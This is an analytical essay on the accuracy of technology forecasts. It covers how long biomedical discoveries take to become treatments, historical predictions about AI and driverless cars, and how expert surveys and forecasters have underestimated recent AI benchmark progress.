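Suppose an expert predicted in 1990 that a machine would arrive in 2010. If it arrived in 2018, a Japanese panel meeting in 2020 would count the prediction as a success. Kott and Perconti would count it as a failure because the machine missed its deadline, and so would Fye and colleagues, whose window would have closed in 2016. If the machine arrived in 2002, the Japanese panel and Kott and Perconti would count the prediction as a success, but Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because the machine came too early.

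The same set of forecasts could therefore score 70% or 14%. The stricter rule is the relevant one for judging whether possible things come soon, and by that rule most long-range forecasts have been wrong about the date. The looser rules come closer to measuring whether things happen eventually, and by those rules the experts did fairly well. The lists of forecasts also differ, and nobody has scored one list by all of these rules, so exactly how much of the gap is due to scoring is unknown.

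### What the punctual fields have in common

Comparisons *within* each record are safer because the rules are the same for every field, and their results agree. Computing did better than other fields in Albright's review, in Kott and Perconti's, and in the data of Fye and colleagues. In Japan, it had a high share of topics that came true in full.

Albright's explanation is that computers and communications had already been getting steadily better and cheaper by 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. This fits the finding that quantitative methods are best at predicting dates, but it is still a hypothesis. Fye and colleagues said their data could not explain computing's advantage, and Kott and Perconti called the reasons for the advantage they found "far from obvious".

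The reasons the Japanese panels gave for failure suggest some others. Energy and transport projects are expensive, and many need public consent, as the nuclear waste topic did. A company can replace a disappointing chip in a year or two, but the builders of a power station or a railway may wait a decade to learn from their mistakes. In medicine, money and consent were less often the obstacle. Researchers mostly failed because they didn't understand the disease well enough, and they had no trend from which to predict when they would.

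The 1992 respondents expected that by 2009 better checking methods would let programmers write large programs quickly and without errors. The panels judged this unrealised because of technical difficulty, even though chips had become far faster. Forecasters can use a trend in speed or price to predict when a technology will arrive only if they know what speed or price will be enough, and nobody knew that for error-free software.

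## From mechanism to treatment in biotechnology

A researcher who cures a sick mouse has shown that the treatment's mechanism works in a living animal, which is much more than showing that it breaks no law of nature. Patients also badly want the treatment and drug companies are looking for products to sell, so a possible treatment should arrive soon if possible technologies do so in any field.

### Three attempts to measure the wait

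Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003), in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, searched six major basic-science journals from 1979 to 1983 for papers that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. They found 101, and checked what had become of each promise by October 2002:

- 27 had led to at least one published randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment.
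- 19 had led to at least one such trial with a favourable result.
- 5 had a licence for clinical use.
- 1 was in wide use.

So about one in twenty of the promising findings led to a licensed treatment within roughly two decades. Findings that hadn't led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years seldom led to one later. Human testing came about eight times faster when an author worked in industry, though companies may have joined the most promising projects. Like the Japanese surveys, the study includes failures as well as successes. But some of the 101 findings were probably wrong, so the study tracks what happened to promising claims rather than proven mechanisms.

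In 2008 the same group published a paper in *Science*, quoted in Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research*, that traced 32 treatments back to the first description of the substance. Each had been reported as effective between 1990 and 2004 in a study with at least 1,000 citations. The median time from first description to the first such study was 24 years, and the middle half of the cases ranged from 14 to 44. The median was 17 years for claims that held up and 44 for those that later research contradicted or weakened. Vitamin E, for instance, had been around for decades before anyone claimed that it prevented heart disease. For a treatment that works, 17 years is therefore probably the better guide. A blogger objected in *The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008) that the citation rule favours common diseases and missed bone marrow transplants and the antibodies used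 against cancer.

McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, started the clock earlier, when research on a drug's target took off. A **target** is the molecule in the body that a drug acts on. They counted the papers on each target and fitted an S-shaped curve:

log N = log L ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

N is the number of papers published by year t, L is the eventual total, r is the growth rate and t₀ is the midpoint. Growth accelerates most sharply 1.32/r years before the midpoint, a point called initiation, and slows most sharply 1.32/r years after it, when the target is called established. With r at about 0.105, the two points are 25 years apart.

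The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 138 new drugs from 2010 to 2014, and the targets of 102 of them fitted the curve. The median target took 25 years to become established, 28 or 29 to reach a first clinical trial and 36 to yield an approved drug. The FDA approved no drug before its target was established. Ivacaftor, a pill for cystic fibrosis, is typical. Research on the faulty protein began to accelerate around 1976, and the FDA approved the drug in 2012.

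Those 36 years begin before many of the targets had been identified. An earlier study that counted from the papers describing the target or first lead compound found a median of 22 years. A companion paper on cancer drugs, McNamee and Ledley's *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer*, found an average of 41 years from initiation to approval, while trials and review took only about seven.

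Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The Answer Is 17 Years, What Is the Question*, reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found few comparable, because they measured different things from different starting points. A forecaster therefore shouldn't average the figures of 17, 24 and 36 years. But all three are well over a decade, and they leave out treatments that never arrived.

### One in fifteen

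Even a drug that reaches human trials will probably fail. Phase I mainly tests safety in a small group, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a large group. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives the share that got through each phase, and then through regulatory review, from 2014 to 2023:

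0.47 × 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92 ≈ 6.7%

In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* uses data on 10,954 programmes and reports that the figure was 7.9% three years earlier. A programme is one drug for one disease, so a drug that fails against three cancers and works against a fourth counts as one success in four. Norstella attributes part of the fall to companies trying to treat harder diseases and abandoning weak drugs sooner, neither of which is a bad sign in itself.

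Still, 80 to 91% of drugs entering trials have failed throughout the period since 1963, according to the published rates that Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) gathered in *Need for NAMs*. About 77% of the failures had biological causes, such as the drug not working or doing harm. Several of the researchers belong to groups that campaign against animal testing, which they blame for the failures, but their totals agree with the industry's own. The failure rate did not fall over those six decades, even though biologists sequenced the human genome and learned to make antibodies to order.

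### Where the years go

A treatment has to get past several obstacles, and success with one doesn't help much with the next.

1. **Target.** Researchers need a molecule that matters to the disease in people as well as in mice. Ioannidis (2006), in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, cites a review of 1,026 stroke treatments tested in animals. Those that went on to human testing had protected the animals' brains no better than those that didn't.
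2. **Delivery.** The drug has to reach the right cells and survive the journey. The liver is relatively easy, because it takes up particles from the blood. The brain is much harder.
3. **Toxicity.** Animal tests take months, and doctors then raise the dose slowly in small groups of people. Rare harms may appear only after thousands have taken the drug.
4. **Trials.** Doctors must find suitable patients, treat them and wait. A test of a year's treatment takes at least a year.
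5. **Manufacture.** A factory must produce batches that are all alike. For some cell therapies, each patient needs a separate batch.
6. **Approval.** Regulators usually take about a year to review the evidence, or less for urgent drugs.

Cystic fibrosis shows how these obstacles can affect both the route to a treatment and its timing. People who expected the discovery of the gene to lead to a treatment were right, but they were mostly wrong about how and when. Scientists isolated the gene in 1989, and the obvious treatment was to put a working copy into the lungs. Doctors first tried this in patients in 1993, but lungs are good at keeping out viruses and other particles, and regulators have still not approved a gene therapy for the disease. Patients instead got pills that repair the faulty protein. Ivacaftor helped only a few per cent of them, and a combination that suits about 90% arrived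 in 2019, thirty years after the gene was isolated.

### Gene therapy

In 1972 Theodore Friedmann and Richard Roblin proposed in *Science* that doctors might one day treat inherited diseases by giving patients working genes. The first approved trial began in September 1990 at the US National Institutes of Health. Doctors took white blood cells from Ashanti DeSilva, a four-year-old with a severe immune deficiency, used a virus to insert the gene she lacked, and returned the cells. She did well, but she kept taking the missing enzyme as a drug, so nobody could tell how much the gene had helped.

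By 1995 regulators had approved more than 100 gene therapy trials, and an expert panel concluded that none had clearly shown a benefit. Researchers knew the mechanism worked, because the viruses used in the trials put working genes into cells in a dish. The difficulty was getting enough of the gene into enough of the right cells safely, and making the effect last long enough.

Jesse Gelsinger, who was 18, died in September 1999, four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania injected him with a virus meant to carry a gene into his liver. He had a mild form of a disease in which the liver fails to clear ammonia. The virus set off an overwhelming immune reaction.

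At about the same time, doctors in Paris achieved the first clear success by giving working immune systems to children born without them. But the virus they used to deliver the gene inserted it at unpredictable places in the children's DNA. In five of the 20 children treated there and in a similar London trial, the insertion helped cause leukaemia, and one of the five died. McNamee and colleagues describe earlier work which found that every gene-therapy programme begun at this early stage failed.

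Researchers then spent much of the next decade developing safer carriers. European regulators approved Glybera, for a rare disorder of fat metabolism, in 2012, but hardly anyone bought it and the maker withdrew it five years later. The FDA approved Luxturna, for an inherited form of blindness, in 2017, and Zolgensma, for a fatal muscle-wasting disease of infants, in 2019. The first approved product in the West came 22 years after the first trial, and the first that doctors went on using came 27 years after it. Toxicity remains a problem. In 2025 two boys died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, an approved gene therapy for muscular dystrophy.

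The fastest case so far also came that year. KJ Muldoon was born in August 2024 with another disease that stops the liver clearing ammonia. A team in Philadelphia designed a gene editor to correct one letter of his DNA, tested it in animals and gave him the first dose about six months after his diagnosis. Tiny fat particles, rather than a virus, carried the editor to his liver. After three doses he could eat more protein and take less medicine, but with only one patient and no comparison group, researchers can't tell how well the treatment works or how long its effects will last.

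The team needed only six months, 25 years after Gelsinger's death, partly because it could use CRISPR gene editing from 2012, a 2016 version that changes single letters of DNA, and fat particles that had already carried an approved drug to the liver. It also skipped the three phases of trials because only one person in the world needed that exact product. The next patient with a liver disease may benefit from most of this work, but a patient with a brain disease may not, because the problem of delivering gene editing to the brain is still largely unsolved.

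### mRNA vaccines

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, less than eleven months later. People often cite this as proof that researchers can develop treatments quickly when they are determined to.

The vaccine carries messenger RNA (mRNA), a temporary copy of genetic instructions. The body's cells use it to make a piece of the virus, which the immune system learns to recognize. By 1990, researchers had shown that mouse muscle could make proteins from injected mRNA. But RNA breaks down quickly and sets off inflammation. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that altering one of its building blocks prevented much of the inflammation. Other groups spent years developing the fat particles that carry RNA into cells, and in 2018 regulators approved a different RNA drug that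 used them. Research on earlier coronaviruses had identified the spike protein as the target, and by 2017 scientists knew how to hold it in the right shape. About thirty years passed between the mouse experiment and the vaccine, close to the medians above.

Everything after that went quickly in 2020. Moderna settled its vaccine's design within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence and injected its first volunteer on 16 March. Companies overlapped the trial phases, and governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. This saved time by risking money, without skipping the large trials.

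High infection rates also shortened the Covid-19 vaccine trials, because a trial of this kind ends when enough participants have fallen ill. Pfizer's main analysis used 170 cases of Covid-19 among some 43,000 people, with 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group, for an efficacy of about 1 − 8/162 = 95%. If infections had been ten times rarer, the trial would have needed roughly ten times as many volunteers or ten times as long.

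Most people's immune systems also clear the coronavirus without help, so researchers had good reason to expect that a vaccine could work. They lacked that reason with HIV, which the immune system almost never clears. The Japanese panel expected an HIV vaccine by 2003, but the technology behind the coronavirus vaccines has not yet produced one.

### Living much longer

Several drugs lengthen the lives of mice, one by up to about a quarter, but nobody has shown that any drug slows ageing in people. Forecasts of much longer lives therefore depend on treatments that are at an earlier stage than gene therapy was in 1990.

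The demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues argued against such forecasts in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024). They defined radical life extension as a gain of 0.3 years of life expectancy per calendar year. They examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the United States, Hong Kong and eight countries with long-lived populations, and found that gains in life expectancy had slowed in almost all of these places. They thought it unlikely that more than 15% of women or 5% of men would live to 100 unless ageing itself could be slowed.

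The main reason is that preventing an infant's death adds perhaps eighty years of life, while preventing an 85-year-old's adds only a few. An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years, so a cure that halved every adult's risk would add only about eight years. To add 65 years that way, medicine would have to cut the risk by a factor of more than 250. Slowing ageing would do far more. If the risk at 30 is 1 in 2,000 a year and then doubles every 16 years instead of every eight, the most common age at death rises from about 90 to about 133.

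Some critics of this kind of pessimism point to its failed predictions. James Vaupel and Jim Oeppen showed in 2002 that the highest national life expectancy for women had risen by about two and a half years a decade since 1840, passing one supposed ceiling after another. At that rate, it would have reached just over 89 by 2019, but life expectancy for Japanese women, which was the highest in 2000, had reached only about 87.5, so the later evidence on the trend favours Olshansky.

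The biologist Steven Austad has a different objection, that past death rates provide no information about drugs nobody has yet used. In 2000 he bet Olshansky that someone alive at the time would live to 150. Olshansky's paper makes an exception for treatments that slow ageing, so the two men disagree mainly about whether anyone will develop such treatments, which can't be determined from past death rates.

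Even if a drug worked, proving it would take a very long time. People aged 60 who started taking it in 2040 would not turn 130 until 2110. Instead of waiting, researchers hope to use "ageing clocks", which estimate biological age from chemicals in the blood, but nobody has shown that lowering this estimate makes people live longer. A trial to test whether the diabetes drug metformin delays the diseases of old age would take about six years, and its organisers were still looking for the money a decade after proposing it.

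### Eggs and sperm from stem cells

Making eggs or sperm from ordinary body cells would let many infertile people and same-sex couples have children genetically related to both parents. In 2016 Katsuhiko Hayashi and colleagues in Japan turned cells from a mouse's tail into eggs that produced healthy, fertile pups. In 2023 his group made eggs from the cells of male mice, though only seven of 630 embryos became pups.

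In 2008 the Hinxton Group, an international panel of scientists and ethicists, reported predictions that human eggs or sperm made from stem cells were five to fifteen years away. That range ended in 2023, and in 2025 Hayashi told *The Guardian* that viable lab-grown human sperm were still about seven years away.

Optimists can rightly cite a Japanese team's 2024 report that it could grow the precursors of human eggs and sperm in large numbers. The next step is harder because the cells must halve their chromosomes correctly, a process that starts before birth in a human ovary and finishes years later. In 2025, a team in Oregon tried a shortcut, putting the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs. About 9% of the fertilised eggs grew into six-day embryos, all with abnormal chromosomes, and the team estimated that clinical use was at least ten years away.

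The first usable human egg would also be only a demonstration. A mouse grows up and breeds within a few months, so researchers can check several generations in a year, but doctors would have to follow children for decades to learn whether a method harms them. David Friedman's argument suggests that somebody in a permissive country may well go ahead sooner, so a first birth within fifteen years is much easier to imagine than a routine treatment.

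### Will AI compress the decades?

Dario Amodei argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He reasoned that roughly one major discovery a year drives the field, that a few very able people make most of these discoveries, and that many could have come earlier. For example, biologists had seen the CRISPR system in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. He thought millions of expert AI systems might make such discoveries ten times faster. He expected the results to include a doubling of the human lifespan, to about 150.

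Amodei is fairly careful about the obstacles. He chose a tenfold speedup rather than a hundredfold one because cells and animals take time to grow and trials take time to run. He also argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. This argument has some merit, since a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients to show it. His forecast starts from the arrival of powerful AI, which he thought could come as early as 2026, so a slow year for drug companies now doesn't refute it.

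Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, made a looser forecast on American television in 2025. Asked about curing all disease with AI, he said it might be within reach in a decade or so, adding "I don't see why not". Seeing no obstacle is a reason to think such a cure is possible, but a much weaker reason to expect it within a decade. Drugmakers launched 79 new drugs worldwide in 2025, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), and there are some 7,000 rare diseases, most with no approved treatment. At that rate, launching one drug for each would take almost ninety years. Custom gene editing might shorten this greatly, because a new patient may need only a small change to an existing product, but so far this applies only to organs the editor can reach.

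AI has shortened some early steps. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape in minutes, while measuring it in a laboratory could take years. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to pick a target for a fatal lung-scarring disease and to design a drug, rentosertib, to act on that target. Insilico went from target to a candidate ready for safety testing in about 18 months, according to its *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026). That stage often takes three or four years.

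But trials are not getting faster. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) puts the time from first human test to approval at 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. Enrolling patients took 16.3 months, up from 14.9 the year before, and the gaps between trials grew by three months. The article, written by an executive at IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies, suggests AI could shorten those gaps by helping companies prepare each trial earlier.

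Rentosertib illustrates the effect on total development time. Insilico had its candidate in early 2021 and gave the drug to its first Phase III patient in September 2026. Insilico Medicine (2026) reported that the lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of that phase if all goes well, which means around 2030. If AI saved about two years at the beginning, it shortened development from about thirteen years to eleven.

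AI could still help a great deal by choosing better drugs. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small companies passed Phase I in the latest three-year window, well above similar programmes without AI. They did no better than their peers in Phase II, and too few had finished Phase III to compare. The group was small, and success rates across the industry hadn't changed. If every drug passed Phase I at that rate and the later rates stayed the same, overall success would rise from 6.7% to

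0.75 × 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92 ≈ 10.6%

This would be a large gain for the industry, but nearly nine drugs in ten would still fail. Phase II, the first real test of whether the biology was right, would still have the lowest pass rate of any phase.

Individual results are mixed. In rentosertib's 12-week Phase IIa trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest daily dose and fell by 20.3 on placebo, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. That is promising, but the patients were split among four groups, so each average comes from fewer than twenty people. The new trial will treat 320 patients for a year. Other candidates have failed, including an eczema cream from the British company BenevolentAI that did no better than placebo in 2023. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026)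 reports that Verge Genomics' drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, got no further than an early trial.

No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill. The FDA should decide on it in early 2027. In its Phase III trials, about 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% on placebo. Its discoverers combined machine learning with physics simulations to search for a molecule that would act on a target biologists already knew, and their head of research doesn't call it an AI drug. Rentosertib, whose target also came from AI, is a better test of whether AI can find new biology. Its main results are due in late 2029.

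## Past predictions about AI that came too early or too late

People have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and enough of those dates have passed to check the predictions. The best-known predictions were decades too early. More recently, AI has reached a number of milestones earlier than forecast, some by many years.

### Simon and Newell in 1957

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made four predictions in a 1957 talk, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes at length. Within ten years, they said:

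- a digital computer "will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it;
- a computer "will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem";
- a computer would write music that critics accepted "as possessing considerable aesthetic value";
- most psychological theories would be computer programs or "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

Some copies of the last prediction stop at "qualitative statements", which would cover almost any theory. Gigerenzer and Goldstein give the full wording.

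Simon and Newell based these dates on working programs. With Cliff Shaw, they had written the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* and gave a neater proof of one than the book did. Simon also mentioned a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, another that designed small electric motors, and several that could play basic chess. He warned that such examples were "still very few".

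IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, forty years after Simon predicted that a computer would do so within ten. A computer proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996. The predictions about music and psychology are harder to judge. In an e-mail exchange about the source of the chess prediction (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called all four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

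### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon also wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced this prediction to 1960, so the deadline was 1980. Writers usually date it to 1965, when it appeared in Simon's book *The Shape of Automation*.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon wrote in the same passage that people would keep an economic advantage in some jobs. His examples were rough manual work, operating earth-moving equipment and services that depend on meeting people face to face. This context changes how to read his forecast for employment, but his technical claim was still wrong, since no machine in 1980 could do most of the work people did, at any price.

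### Minsky in 1967 and 1970

Marvin Minsky of MIT predicted in his 1967 textbook *Computation* that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and researchers would have "substantially solved" the problem of making machines intelligent. Like Simon, he pointed to existing programs, including ones that learned to play games, solved abstract mathematical problems and handled some ordinary language. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline for his prediction passed in the 1990s.

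It is much less certain that Minsky made a bolder prediction attributed to him. In the Life magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) quoted him as expecting a machine "with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this as soon as he saw it in print, wrote a long rebuttal, and later said that Darrach had made it up.

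There are good reasons to believe Minsky. Darrach's article opens with the robot Shakey pushing a block off a platform, but Bert Raphael, one of its builders, said his team was changing computers at the time and never demonstrated anything for Darrach. The article also gives Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. Minsky said he had actually agreed with a colleague's estimate of four to four hundred years, though Muehlhauser found no record of him endorsing that range before 1981. Minsky's 1967 sentence is safer to quote.

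Darrach also reported that a chess program called Mac Hack could beat some gifted amateurs and would probably "master the masters" in four or five years. Computers took 27 years to do that.

### What the early optimists assumed

Simon and Minsky were arguing from demonstrations, not from bare possibility, but their assumption about how far those programs were from general intelligence was wrong. This was another instance of the first-step fallacy. According to the histories Muehlhauser consulted, many early researchers believed that a machine that played great chess would have captured the core of human thought, and some expected to find out how people think within a few years.

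Other forecasters were more cautious. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, said in 1961 that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate the brain exactly, but he did not infer from this when it would happen. Someone would first have to describe the brain in full detail, which nobody could do, and the imitation might run very slowly. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

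In the first known survey, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated when human-level AI would arrive. Of these, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. Most expected a longer wait than the prominent researchers who made the famous predictions.

### Ninety-five dated predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. They reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if it gave a range. Of the 62 that they labelled expert predictions, 21 (34%) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years in the future, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). They concluded that experts' dates were indistinguishable from non-experts'.

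That conclusion came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the column Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded how someone reached a prediction, so the label "expert authority" did not mean the person was an expert. Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by who had made them.

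| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but people working specifically on AGI gave the nearest dates, which fits what Tichy found among specialists in other fields.

The clustering at around twenty years remained after the correction, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. In an edited version of the same collection, about 70% of the predictions came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a group of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. Armstrong and Sotala also found the same pattern among 15 predictions that had already failed. But a prediction made in 2000 for 2060 could not have failed by 2012, so the failed group had to consist mostly of predictions with short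 timelines.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the **Maes-Garreau claim** that people date a hoped-for technology to just before their own deaths. Pattie Maes of MIT had noticed in 1993 that colleagues who predicted that minds would be copied into computers tended to expect it around their seventieth birthdays. Of the 55 predictors whose life expectancy Armstrong and Sotala could estimate, only 12 (22%) gave a date within five years of their expected death, so the two rejected the claim.

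A looser version, that people expect AI within their own lifetimes, is harder to test. A forty-year-old who predicts AI in twenty years expects to live to see it, but might have made the same prediction without considering their own lifespan.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars had given impressive demonstrations by 1995. That year, a Carnegie Mellon University minivan steered itself for 98.2% of the roughly 2,800-mile trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while researchers worked the brakes and accelerator. Ernst Dickmanns's team in Munich also sent a Mercedes to Denmark and back that year, mostly under computer control.

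The driver handled the remaining 1.8%, about 50 miles. American drivers kill someone roughly once every 80 million miles, so the minivan was very far from replacing them, even if it looked good on a clear motorway.

In 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA held a desert race for driverless vehicles, and the best one covered about 7 of the 142 miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year. By 2016 Google's cars had driven about two million miles on public roads with safety drivers, and several companies had announced dates for introducing driverless cars.

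| Company | Announced in 2016 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ford | Cars without steering wheels in a ride service by 2021 | The firm developing its system, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
| Lyft | Most of its rides in self-driving cars within five years | People still drove nearly all of them in 2021 |
| Tesla | A trip from Los Angeles to New York without human control by the end of 2017 | No such trip in 2017 |

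Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, opened a service without safety drivers to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. A prediction that driverless taxis would operate somewhere by 2021 would therefore have been right, though predicting them in most cities by then would have been badly wrong.

By February 2026 Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week and had expanded to ten US metropolitan areas. A safety recall in December 2025 covered 3,067 of its vehicles, about one in 100,000 of the nearly 300 million vehicles registered in the United States. The recall concerned cars that had driven past stopped school buses, a rare situation in which a mistake could kill a child.

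Waymo reported that over 127 million miles, up to September 2025, its cars had about 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. The comparison is the company's own and covers places it chose, but the difference is large. It is still too little driving to compare deaths. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND worked out in 2016 how far a fleet would have to go. If cars cause λ deaths a mile, the chance of no deaths in N miles is about e^(−λN). At the human rate of the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that chance falls to 5% when

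N = 3.0 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was safer than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than twelve years to cover that distance. Engineers may also have to repeat part of the testing after a major change to the software.

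### Radiologists

In October 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten, a period that ends this month.

Hinton had strong evidence that neural networks could interpret images. They had overtaken every other method of labelling photographs in 2012, and by late 2016 Google had one that detected eye disease in diabetics about as well as specialists. Yet demand for radiologists rose. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American programmes were offering a record 1,208 training posts and average pay had reached $520,000, 48% more than in 2015.

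Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only reading images. That narrower claim has held up better. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading. But most approved products do one task on one kind of scan, and many do worse at hospitals whose scanners or patients differ from those in their training data. Radiologists also spend much of their day advising other doctors and talking to patients. And when scans become quicker to read, doctors may order more of them.

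### Forecasts that AI beat

The AI Impacts surveys asked researchers about particular milestones as well as human-level AI. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the 2016 and 2022 answers with what had happened by 2023. Six milestones arrived earlier than the median dates the 352 experts gave in 2016 and six arrived later, so their forecasts looked well balanced.

The experts surveyed in 2022 did much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than they predicted and none came later, and they had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. ChatGPT reached five of the nine three months after the survey closed, although the experts' median forecasts for those five had ranged from four to ten years. They even gave future dates for things AI had already done. For example, they expected a program to beat top professionals at poker in 2027, but one had done so in 2019.

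| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
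| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |

In November 2025, after Alexander wrote, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its mathematics model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, on which the best student scored 90.

Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a wait that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, regardless of when they are asked. Over the six years between surveys, the typical milestone's predicted date moved three years later. If he is right, the 2016 group was partly lucky, because people who always say "six years" look prescient when the technology happens to be six years away and foolish when it is three months away.

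People who specialise in forecasting were also too cautious. In 2021 the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters to predict AI scores on several tests. The best system at the time scored about 7% on MATH, a set of school competition problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. However, AI systems improved more slowly than the forecasters expected at resisting images altered to fool them.

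The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 and checked its early results in 2025. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the progress that occurred.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score (questions across 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
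| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts' median year for the gold medal was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035. AI systems reached the standard in July 2025. The experts gave each of the four outcomes a higher probability than the superforecasters did. The outcomes were far from independent, because the same advances in language models raised all the scores, so together they were closer to one large surprise than to four. Had they been independent, the probability of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'.

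The institute wrote in 2026 that recent test results suggest the median member of its regular expert panel is also substantially underestimating progress.

Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Prieto (2023) reports in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* that, in a set of 111 questions about AI progress that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, only 69 had an answer by June 2023. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, of which 56 were about AI. Forecasters beat a simple statistical rule on both the AI questions and the others, but their advantage on the AI questions was only about 70% as large.

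### Tests that lasted a year or two

Researchers who write tests for AI, usually called benchmarks, try to make them hard enough to last. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate, meaning that the best systems score close to the maximum, within two years of release. Three from 2025 show the speed:

- **FrontierMath Tier 4** consists of research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, and that Epoch AI, which runs the test, had declared it saturated.
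- **ARC-AGI-2** asks for the rule behind a few coloured grids. In March 2025 ordinary language models scored about 0% and the best reasoning systems a few per cent. In February 2026 a version of Google's Gemini 3 scored 84.6%.
- **LiveCodeBench Pro** uses problems from programming contests. In June 2025 the best models solved none of the hard ones without outside tools, and the top model's rating, on the scale used for human contestants, was about 2,100. By February 2026 Google reported about 2,900 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

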